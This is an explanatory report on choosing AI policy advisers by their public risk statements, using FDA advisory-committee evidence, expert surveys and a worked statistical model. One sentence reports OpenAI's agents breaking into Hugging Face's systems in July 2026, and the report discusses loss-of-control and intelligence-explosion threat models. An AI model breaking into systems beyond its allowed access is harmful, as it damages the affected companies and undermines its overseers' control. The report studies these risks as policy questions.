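# Choosing AI Policy Advisers by Their Public Statements on Risk: Effects on Regulatory Judgment

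## Advisers, public statements and the meaning of bias

An adviser is an outside expert whom a public body appoints to inform a decision that someone else will make. Drug regulators, food agencies and nuclear authorities have worked with advisers for decades, and governments now recruit them for artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations and the European Union each have a scientific panel on AI, Britain has a state institute that tests AI models, and some national governments have AI advisory councils. Most of these bodies need at least some people who understand catastrophic risk, meaning here the chance that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale.

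Many potential advisers have already stated their views on AI risk publicly. Some have signed letters demanding a halt to the most advanced AI work, and others have told reporters that fears about AI are nonsense. An agency that appoints them may be accused of deciding the answer in advance through its choice of experts, but if it avoids them, it may end up with a panel that has never thought hard about the question. Whether the accusation is justified depends on how a public position affects the advice a person later gives, and there is very little direct evidence on that for AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine, mainly from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

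### What experts have said in public

A public risk statement is a signed letter, an article or an interview in which an expert takes a position on how dangerous AI is. The best-known ones are letters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, and the letter has drawn 31,810 signatures. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter covers propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilization, so a person could sign it out of worry about any one of these.

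The other famous text of that year is a single sentence, released on 30 May by a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it contains no proposal. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

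The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers want governments to prohibit the development of AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, while the institute's general list of letters shows 134,015 for the same text, which is a reason not to rely on the totals. The early signers included actors, admirals and Paolo Benanti, whom Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes as an AI adviser to the pope. An adviser can evidently take a public position while in the job as well as before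 it.

The newest of the large letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is also the mildest. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed it to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By 29 July, more than 1,200 had signed, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Individual warnings that autumn were blunter. Hinton and Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Paul Christiano, whom the US government picked in 2024 to head AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, now sees a real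 chance that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Experts who think the danger is overstated have mostly said so in interviews and essays. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity does not worry him "at all". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI already does real harm and carries many real risks, but calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and argues that constant talk of them has made matters worse. Yet he also signed the pause letter in 2023, according to a report from The Verge reposted by the blog Joe.My.God.

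### Three ways to treat a signature

An agency drawing up a shortlist can choose people who signed a public statement on AI risk, on the theory that they take the worst cases seriously. It can exclude signatories to keep out people who seem to have already made up their minds. Or it can ignore signatures and consider only skills, publications and availability.

A rule for excluding advisers by their public statements is hard to write. Excluding everyone who signed any of the four letters would keep out Bengio but let in LeCun, whose position is just as firm. It would also keep out Marcus, whose opinion on extinction is much nearer to LeCun's than to Bengio's. If the agency widened the rule to cover every public statement on risk, it would exclude all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two chief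 scientists would face objections over their employers in any case.

Signatures on public letters about AI risk are hard to use for choosing advisers because the letters differ. A signer of the 2025 statement wants a prohibition, a signer of the 2026 statement wants the government to be able to slow or stop AI development, and a signer of the one-sentence statement on extinction risk has endorsed no policy. An agency that treats the three as one group will not know which policies its advisers support.

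If an appointing office ignores candidates' public statements on AI risk, the panel's makeup depends on whom colleagues nominate, who accepts, and what the officials in charge prefer. Those officials may have positions of their own. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. The office may also know candidates' views without asking about them.

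### Two meanings of bias

People who object to an appointment of this kind usually call the expert biased, and the word has two meanings that come apart. It can mean distance from the average expert, or it can mean distance from the truth. Write *x* for one adviser's estimate of a risk, *M* for the average estimate among experts in the field, and *T* for the true size of the risk. Distance from the average expert is then *x* − *M*, distance from the truth is *x* − *T*, and a line of algebra connects them:

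*x* − *T* = (*x* − *M*) + (*M* − *T*)

The last term is the error of the field as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts on average put the chance of some disaster at 5% and one adviser puts it at 15%, a gap of 10 points. If the true figure is 20%, the adviser is wrong by 5 points and the average expert by 15. If the true figure is 2%, the adviser is wrong by 13 points and the average expert by 3. The gap is the same in both cases, so an agency that knows only the gap cannot tell whether this adviser would make its panel better or worse.

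An agency can estimate *M* roughly by asking people, but the answer depends on whom it asks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Someone who favours a slowdown is ordinary in that group but might look extreme among economists or ministers. An average can also hide a split. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. When a field is this divided, few people may hold the average view, and a panel of moderates would misrepresent the field.

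Nobody can estimate *T* by asking people. For a drug, years of use in ordinary patients eventually provide a partial answer. For a catastrophe that may happen once or never, each year without one is consistent with both a 5% forecast and a 20% forecast. So critics who call an adviser biased about catastrophic risk have usually shown, at most, that the adviser's views are far from those of other experts. They may be right that the adviser is also wrong, but they need separate arguments for that.

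### Money and opinions

A financial conflict of interest is money or property that an adviser could gain or lose through the decision. A prior position is a view that a member expressed on the committee's question before joining. Some medical writers use the phrase "intellectual conflict of interest" for a prior position that they think compromises a member's impartiality, but the shared word "conflict" makes prior positions and financial interests seem more alike than they are. Unlike shares in a company, an opinion has no price and cannot be sold, and it often comes from the same years of study that made the person worth appointing.

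In drug regulation, one can usually tell how a financial interest would bias an adviser, since one who owns stock in the manufacturer gains from approval. In AI, people disagree about whether warnings of catastrophe help or hurt companies financially. Many of those who have taken positions also have a stake in the industry. Dario Amodei, who signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, runs Anthropic, and LeCun has founded a company called AMI Labs. LeCun told Forlini that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing for the AI business. Marcus argues that each new alarm brings in billions more from venture capitalists and that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer. An AI executive's warning of catastrophe therefore deserves somewhat more weight if LeCun is right, because it goes against the executive's interest, and less if Marcus is right.

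### How an FDA advisory committee works

An advisory committee is a standing group of advisers that answers an agency's questions, often by recorded vote. The FDA has about 30 such committees, each covering its own field, such as cancer drugs or medical devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes current practice at the FDA in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

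Each of the two committees that handle opioid painkillers has 11 core voting members under its charter, one of whom represents consumers. The others may be anesthesiologists, epidemiologists, statisticians or drug safety specialists. Each committee may also have a nonvoting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules, though in April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives where the law allowed. Standing members serve for up to four years. The FDA can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting, and it seems to do so freely. It invited an average of about 29 members to 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, some of them joint sessions, although the two committees together have only 22 core seats. Whoever picks the temporary members therefore has a good deal of influence over who votes. US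 law also requires the membership to be fairly balanced in points of view and functions.

The meetings are public. Members hear the evidence, outsiders have time to speak, and the members then discuss set questions, such as whether the FDA should approve a new drug, and often vote on them. The agency considers the discussion and the vote but makes the decision itself, and may go against the majority.

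Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form listing any investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and contracts that bear on the topic, along with any relevant financial interests of their spouses, dependent children and business partners. FDA staff look for financial conflicts, which come under criminal law, and for "appearance issues", which are relationships or interests that could lead a reasonable person to doubt the member's impartiality. If staff find either, the member steps aside for that meeting (recusal), or the agency lets the member take part because it needs the expertise or thinks the interest too small to matter. This permission is called a waiver for a financial conflict and an "appearance authorization" for an appearance issue.

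Recusals are uncommon, and waivers are rarer. Across the 17 opioid meetings, GAO counted 496 invitations, 15 recusals, seven appearance authorizations and one waiver, which went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA's other drug committees recorded 123 recusals and 51 waivers across 2,566 invitations from June 2018 to late 2024. The cancer drug committee accounted for 57 of those recusals and 24 of the waivers, perhaps because so many cancer specialists work with drug companies.

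The FDA's screening of advisory committee members is designed to find financial conflicts and detects opinions only incidentally. The form asks about speaking and writing roles connected with the topic or the company, but only for the previous 12 months. Even if signing a letter counted as such a role, which is doubtful, someone who signed the AI pause letter in March 2023 would not have had to report it by the summer of 2024. Officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and do not check other sources, which they regard as unreliable or not directly relevant. So nobody at the FDA routinely searches for a member's old articles and interviews, although the agency may raise a question of impartiality on its own initiative at any time. It may also remove a member from a committee for "good cause", which under its regulations includes a demonstrated bias that interferes with the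 ability to give objective advice. Holding an opinion does not meet that standard unless it affects the member's advice in this way.

GAO's recusal counts cover only members who stayed away because of a potential financial conflict, so they don't show how often an opinion has kept someone out. Appearance authorizations would not help an outsider find out either. The FDA granted 123 of them between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, but officials say ethics regulations generally forbid publishing them with reasons, as the agency does with waivers.

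Even the rules on financial conflicts are not fully public. Until 2019 the FDA posted on its website a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a committee member had a financial conflict and could serve anyway. The agency withdrew it to write an update, but by March 2026 it had not published a replacement, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on the subject. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date and post its interim method, and the health department agreed. The rules also have limits. In 2025 the FDA convened five "expert panels" that officials say fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that governs the standing committees.

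### Why the FDA is the nearest comparison

Despite these gaps, no AI body offers a record like that of the FDA committees. They put specific questions to named experts, record how each one voted, publish transcripts and announce waivers, and a separate authority then makes a decision that anyone can compare with the vote. Researchers have compared members' interests with their votes over many years of meetings, and GAO reviewed 16 articles from the past two decades on conflicts of interest among committee participants. As in AI regulation, a company with a great deal at stake wants permission, and the people who know the product best often have ties to the industry. The evidence should carry over fairly well on how experts' ties and opinions relate to their votes, but it carries over badly on whether those votes were right.

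A drug committee usually has controlled clinical trials in front of it, so members with opposite opinions must still argue about the same numbers. An AI panel has laboratory tests of what a model can do and reports of things that have gone wrong, but no agreed way of estimating the chance of a catastrophe from either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and LeCun told Forlini that the episode showed only leaky, badly designed containment. Someone who fears loss of control could see it as an early case of exactly that. On the largest question, what happens when AI systems design their own successors, Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Because there is so little data to settle disagreements, an adviser's prior opinions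 probably count for more on an AI panel than on a drug committee, so FDA findings may understate the effect of those opinions on AI panels.

Drug advisers can also learn how earlier judgments turned out. Several of the opioid meetings dealt with studies that the FDA had required companies to conduct after approval. An AI panel may never have that chance. If the government orders a pause on the panel's advice and no disaster follows, the advisers who warned of danger can say the pause worked, and those who dismissed the risk can say there was nothing to prevent.

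## What signing a statement reveals, and how it shifts a panel

Choosing advisers by whether they signed a statement changes a panel's advice only if signers see the risk differently from non-signers. Such a change is a selection effect, a shift in the panel's average view that comes from who is chosen, even if no member changes their mind. Its size depends mostly on how much experts differ and how closely signing tracks those differences. Surveys give a rough idea of the first, and interviews with signatories give a rougher idea of the second.

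### How far apart the experts are

The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since June 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%.

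The same people give risk estimates for 2100 that differ by a factor of five, depending on how fast they assume AI will progress. Two experts who agree about what very capable AI would do can still report very different risks if one expects it in 2029 and the other in 2060. An agency that read only their public statements would probably take them for opponents.

A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the panel's first three rounds, which included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About half of the variation in their forecasts (51%) came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems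 in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter a chance below 30%. Profession explained very little of the disagreement, so balancing a panel by profession does not ensure a balance of opinion.

Those early rounds dealt with what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. The best source on the spread of opinion about extinction is an older survey. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate that the group's *FAQ* gives as 15%. The broadest question asked for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is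 higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Researchers answered the 2023 survey when GPT-4 was the newest model, and their opinions may well have changed since. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as coming soon. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) took its question word for word from the 2023 survey.

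Estimates of the chance of an AI disaster vary widely, even among people known for worrying about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio, 10–25% from Amodei, 46% from Christiano, more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The numbers rest on different definitions of disaster and often carry no date, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and their figures are much closer to the median expert's 10% for rapid progress than to Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

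In a smaller survey, opinion varied with the kind of work people do. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Of these, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The gap between safety researchers and academics is large, about 1.4 times the standard deviation of all the answers (1.19). But the survey included about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

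### Who answers the surveys

A survey's average, like a panel's, depends on who takes part. Murphy and colleagues compared the people they invited with those who answered. About 14% of the invited experts had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 28% of those who answered. The team applied this label broadly, for instance to anyone working on AI safety. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. On the team's list, 57 of the 1,640 people from industry completed a survey, compared with 96 of the 881 from policy.

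The team then gave less weight to the overrepresented groups, and the overall results barely changed. That is reassuring about forecasts of electricity use and benchmark scores, but much less so about forecasts of catastrophe, which those three rounds did not cover in the same way. Weighting also corrects only for recorded traits. A lab employee who spends 44 minutes on a survey, the median for experts, may think differently from a colleague who doesn't.

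AI Impacts has a stronger defence on the question of extinction. Its invitation did not mention risk, it paid people to take part, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed worriers cannot have produced that figure. However, a number from someone who has barely considered the topic may only mean that they think the risk is small, and the check does not cover people who refused because of the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined on the grounds that many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view. An informal poll by AI Impacts, which it calls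 tiny, suggested that refusals over opinions could explain about 10% of the missing replies, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high.

Self-selection can be far stronger than this when people know the topic in advance. At a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered the AI Impacts question before the talks began, with slightly different wording and brackets instead of a blank space. The median answer fell in the 40–60% bracket, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The changes to the question may explain some of the gap, as may the considerable progress in AI in the two years between the surveys, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend. People who sign public letters select themselves in much the same way.

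### Who signs and who doesn't

Most people who sign a letter did not write it. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 pause letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*. Everyone else could only sign the text as written or decline.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed. They emailed 143 signatories and heard from 37, 21 of whom gave interviews. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought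 that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The respondents shared a sense that AI development was moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution.

Two students did the study as coursework, and the people who replied to them may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. Even so, it shows that an official who assumes that anyone who signed the pause letter expects AI to kill everyone will often be wrong.

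Employers also affect who signs. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to back the pause letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, although two months later several company heads signed the extinction statement, which asked nothing of them. By July 2026 the companies had changed their position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the finished statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing a text that an employer helped to write takes much less conviction than signing one against the employer's wishes, so an agency can learn less from it about the person.

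A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Nearly a quarter of them, 267 people, signed anonymously, so an agency could not identify them whether it wanted to exclude signatories or recruit them. Everyone on the list signed as company staff, so it gives no information about academics or civil servants. Officials in many countries must stay publicly neutral on policy, so a civil servant's missing signature does not show that they are unconcerned about AI risk.

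Some people share the worry but refuse to sign because a short statement leaves out distinctions they care about. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* tries to persuade them, arguing that the public would be astonished to learn how many experts are worried and that a text with every nuance would not reach the public. Of two equally worried experts, one may find this persuasive and sign, while the other, who is more particular about wording, does not. People whom nobody would call worried also sign such documents. LeCun, for example, agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of guidelines for AI.

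### One signature, many policies

The comments that 70 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* left beside their names suggest how they might vote on an actual rule. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation of the most advanced AI "now, before it's too late". Dawn Song, a research vice-president at Meta, calls deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and wants the tools built but perhaps never used. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because a planned slowdown would do less damage than an improvised one, but believes a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls the endorsement conflicted and fears both regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves, and governments using powerful AI for their own ends.

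Suppose a government asked these five people whether to require a licence for training the largest models. Surraco would very probably say yes, Krisciunas might well say no, and the other three would want to see the details. Their signatures establish only that all five support an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

Signatures on one letter are also a poor guide to signatures on another. The programmer Willison (2026) compared several open letters from that summer. Anthropic did not sign one about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but its chief executive and other leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Experts who worry about catastrophe can still disagree about whether releasing open-weight models makes it more likely, by spreading dangerous abilities, or less likely, by letting outsiders inspect the models.

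### A worked example

A simple model shows how these facts combine. In this model, a single number represents how worried each AI expert is. The average is 0, and the unit is the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average. The numbers follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so about two in three experts fall between −1 and 1. The most worried 20% sign a statement, and nobody else does.

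The line between signing and not signing then falls at 0.84. The average of everyone above such a line equals the height of the bell curve at that point, 0.280, divided by the share of people above it:

0.280 / 0.20 = 1.40

The other 80% have to balance the signatories for the whole field to average 0, so their own average is −0.280 / 0.80 = −0.35. If signatories fill a share *s* of a panel's seats, and the agency picks at random within each group, the panel's expected average is

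1.40*s* − 0.35(1 − *s*) = 1.75*s* − 0.35

On a panel of 12, replacing one non-signatory with a signatory therefore raises the average by about 0.15. The table's last column gives the panel's expected position on one rule, assuming that worry about catastrophe only moderately predicts positions on that rule.

| Signatories on a panel of 12 | Average worry | Average support for a rule, if the correlation is 0.5 |
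|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Two | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Four | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All 12 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

Chance alone also moves a panel. The average of 12 experts drawn at random from the whole field typically differs from the field's average of 0 by 1/√12, or 0.29. Signatories make up a fifth of the field, and a panel that gives them four of its 12 seats leans by 0.23, which is less than the typical chance error. A critic who called that panel stacked would be objecting to a shift that random selection could easily have produced. A panel made up only of signatories leans by almost five times the typical chance error, which random selection would not plausibly produce.

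An all-signatory panel would also have a much narrower range of views. The standard deviation among signatories is 0.47, less than half that of the field. None scores below 0.84, so nobody on the panel would hold the average expert's view or a more relaxed one.

The figures so far concern worry in general, but an agency wants advice on something specific, such as whether to require outside testing before a model's release. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. If worry and support for the rule correlate at 0.5, the panel's average support shifts half as much as its average worry. Signatories would then average 0.70 in support for the rule, and the standard deviation among them would rise to 0.90, nearly that of the field. More than a fifth of them would support the rule less than the average expert does.

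The value of 0.5 is a guess. Field treated beliefs about AI as linked if their correlation was 0.25 or higher, and found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing one basic idea in AI safety and thinking the risks overstated. General attitudes to AI thus seem to be loosely connected, and the connection between signing a letter and voting on a rule may be looser still. But signatories of the 2025 statement would agree almost by definition on a question close to its text, such as whether to prohibit superintelligence.

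**Excluding signatories also shifts the panel.** A panel with none of them leans by −0.35, which is more than both the typical chance error of a random panel and the lean of the panel with four signatories. The exclusion rule removes one end of the range of views and keeps the other, though it looks neutral because nobody left on the panel has taken a side in public. If an agency also excluded the least worried 20%, assuming those were the people who had publicly dismissed the risk, the average would return to 0. But the standard deviation would fall to 0.46, about the same as among signatories, so the panel would lose about half of the field's disagreement.

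Excluding the most worried experts may also deprive a panel of knowledge. In Field's survey, 41% of the people unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, believed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Among those familiar with the subject, 15% believed this. Whether reading the research makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read it, an agency that excludes the most worried experts will lose a disproportionate number of those who know the research. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about everyday machine learning, so a panel made up only of them would have gaps too.

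**A bigger panel does not reduce the lean.** Quadrupling the panel without signatories to 48 members cuts its chance error from 0.22 to 0.11 but leaves its lean at −0.35. However many non-signatories the agency appoints, their average will typically be further from the field's than the average of nine experts drawn at random. Surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey with a later one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. More replies do not remove the bias if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

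### What would change the numbers

The example assumes that worry alone decides who signs, but Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signatories show that other factors matter too. If the inclination to sign correlates with worry at 0.7, signatories average 0.98 in worry. They average only 0.49 in their views on a rule if those views correlate with worry at 0.5.

The effect of excluding signatories depends on the share of experts who sign. If only the most worried 5% sign, the rest average −0.11, and an agency can exclude signatories with little effect on the panel. If the most worried half sign, the rest average −0.80, and excluding signatories changes the panel drastically. As more of the field signs statements, the same rule against signatories distorts the panel more.

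Officials tend to appoint people they have heard of rather than draw names at random, and these people may hold stronger opinions than the average signatory. If the agency recruited only from the most worried 5%, its panel would average 2.06 instead of 1.40. An agency that avoided signatories but sought out well-known sceptics would average well below −0.35.

The bell curve is a simplification. In the 2023 survey, estimates of extinction risk had a long tail at the high end, and Field describes two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. If experts really form two camps, a signature mostly identifies the signer's camp. But Field's evidence is a set of correlations between answers, so the camps could overlap a good deal. The long tail also makes it important how a panel combines its views. If 11 members put a risk at 5%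 and one puts it at 95%, the mean is 12.5% and the median is 5%.

The example measures how far each panel is from the average expert, not how far it is from the truth. The all-signatory panel would be closer to the truth than the average expert if the facts justified a level of worry above 0.70 on the example's scale, and the panel without signatories would be closer if they justified a level below about −0.17.

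The average expert has tended to be too cautious, at least about the speed of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift in expert surveys towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel raised their expectations of AI's effect on society within about nine months. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would at least help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

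The same panel put the risk of catastrophe five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so by their own reasoning, experts who have underestimated the speed of progress have probably underestimated the risk too. It is hard to say by how much, because the institute's rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical work, and a proof in number theory is weak evidence about that.

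## Whether taking a public position fixes later judgment

In the worked example, each expert's level of worry was fixed, and only the choice of whom to appoint varied. Critics of appointing signatories often claim that signing also changes the signer. An expert who has said publicly that AI may kill everyone, or that it never will, has a reputation to protect and may judge new evidence less fairly. This would be a commitment effect, a change in how a person weighs new evidence caused by having taken a public position. An agency can correct for a selection effect by appointing a better mix of people, but if there is also a strong commitment effect, even a well-mixed panel will consist of people who no longer weigh new evidence fairly.

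### Telling commitment from selection

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a measure of how far evidence should move someone. Take the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by *B*, the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and a weight *k* can represent how much of the evidence a person accepts:

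log(odds after) = log(odds before) + *k* × log(*B*)

*k* measures how much weight a person gives the evidence, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means giving it full weight. Selection concerns the odds people hold before they see the evidence. Commitment is a fall in *k* caused by speaking in public.

Suppose an expert has publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then evidence appears that is four times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. If the expert gives it full weight, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. At half weight they fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%, and an expert who ignores the evidence stays at 20%. But someone who started at 50% and gave the evidence full weight would also end at 20%. We therefore cannot tell from a single estimate whether an expert is stubborn.

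A clean test would take experts who share an opinion, have a randomly chosen half publish it, show everyone the same new evidence and compare how much each half's opinions changed. Nobody seems to have done this with AI experts. Comparing people who signed a letter with people who didn't can't isolate the effect of signing, because signatories may have been more confident to begin with. Changes of opinion are also hard to measure without knowing the starting opinion. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, observes that people debating these risks hardly ever state the belief they start from.

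### Experiments on commitment

In the classic experiment on public commitment, Deutsch and Gerard (1955, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*) gave 101 psychology students an easy task, picking which of three lines matched a given one in length. Some sat face to face with three accomplices of the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three fellow students. In 24 of the 36 trials, the accomplices or the lights all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often, on average, a student went along with them.

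| What the student did before seeing the others' answers | Errors behind a partition | Errors face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote an answer on an erasable pad and wiped it after the trial | 3.90 | Not tried |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet, later thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote an answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote down an answer became much harder to sway. Signing the answer made no measurable difference when students sat behind a partition. Face to face, those who signed gave way somewhat more often than those who wrote an answer without signing it. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students who could not erase their answers felt as if others could see what they had written, even without a signature.

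The group was wrong, so the students who stuck to their first answers were right, and commitment made them more accurate. An adviser who has already taken a position may likewise be harder for a confident chair or a large majority to sway, which an agency might welcome. But the experiment tested resistance to other people's opinions, so it cannot show how the students would have responded to direct evidence, such as a measurement with a ruler.

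Repeating an opinion may make it more extreme. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies, the first of which varied how often people expressed their attitudes. It concludes that repetition explains at least part of why groups tend to become more extreme as they talk. An expert who gives the same interview every month may therefore be at more risk of this than one who signed a letter once.

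Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it, comes closer to an adviser's situation. In a 1976 experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive dividing $20 million between a company's two divisions. One division had already received development money, and students were told how it had done since. Students who had chosen that division themselves and saw it fail gave it about $13 million. Those whose choice had done well, or who were told someone else had made the choice, gave it roughly $9 million.

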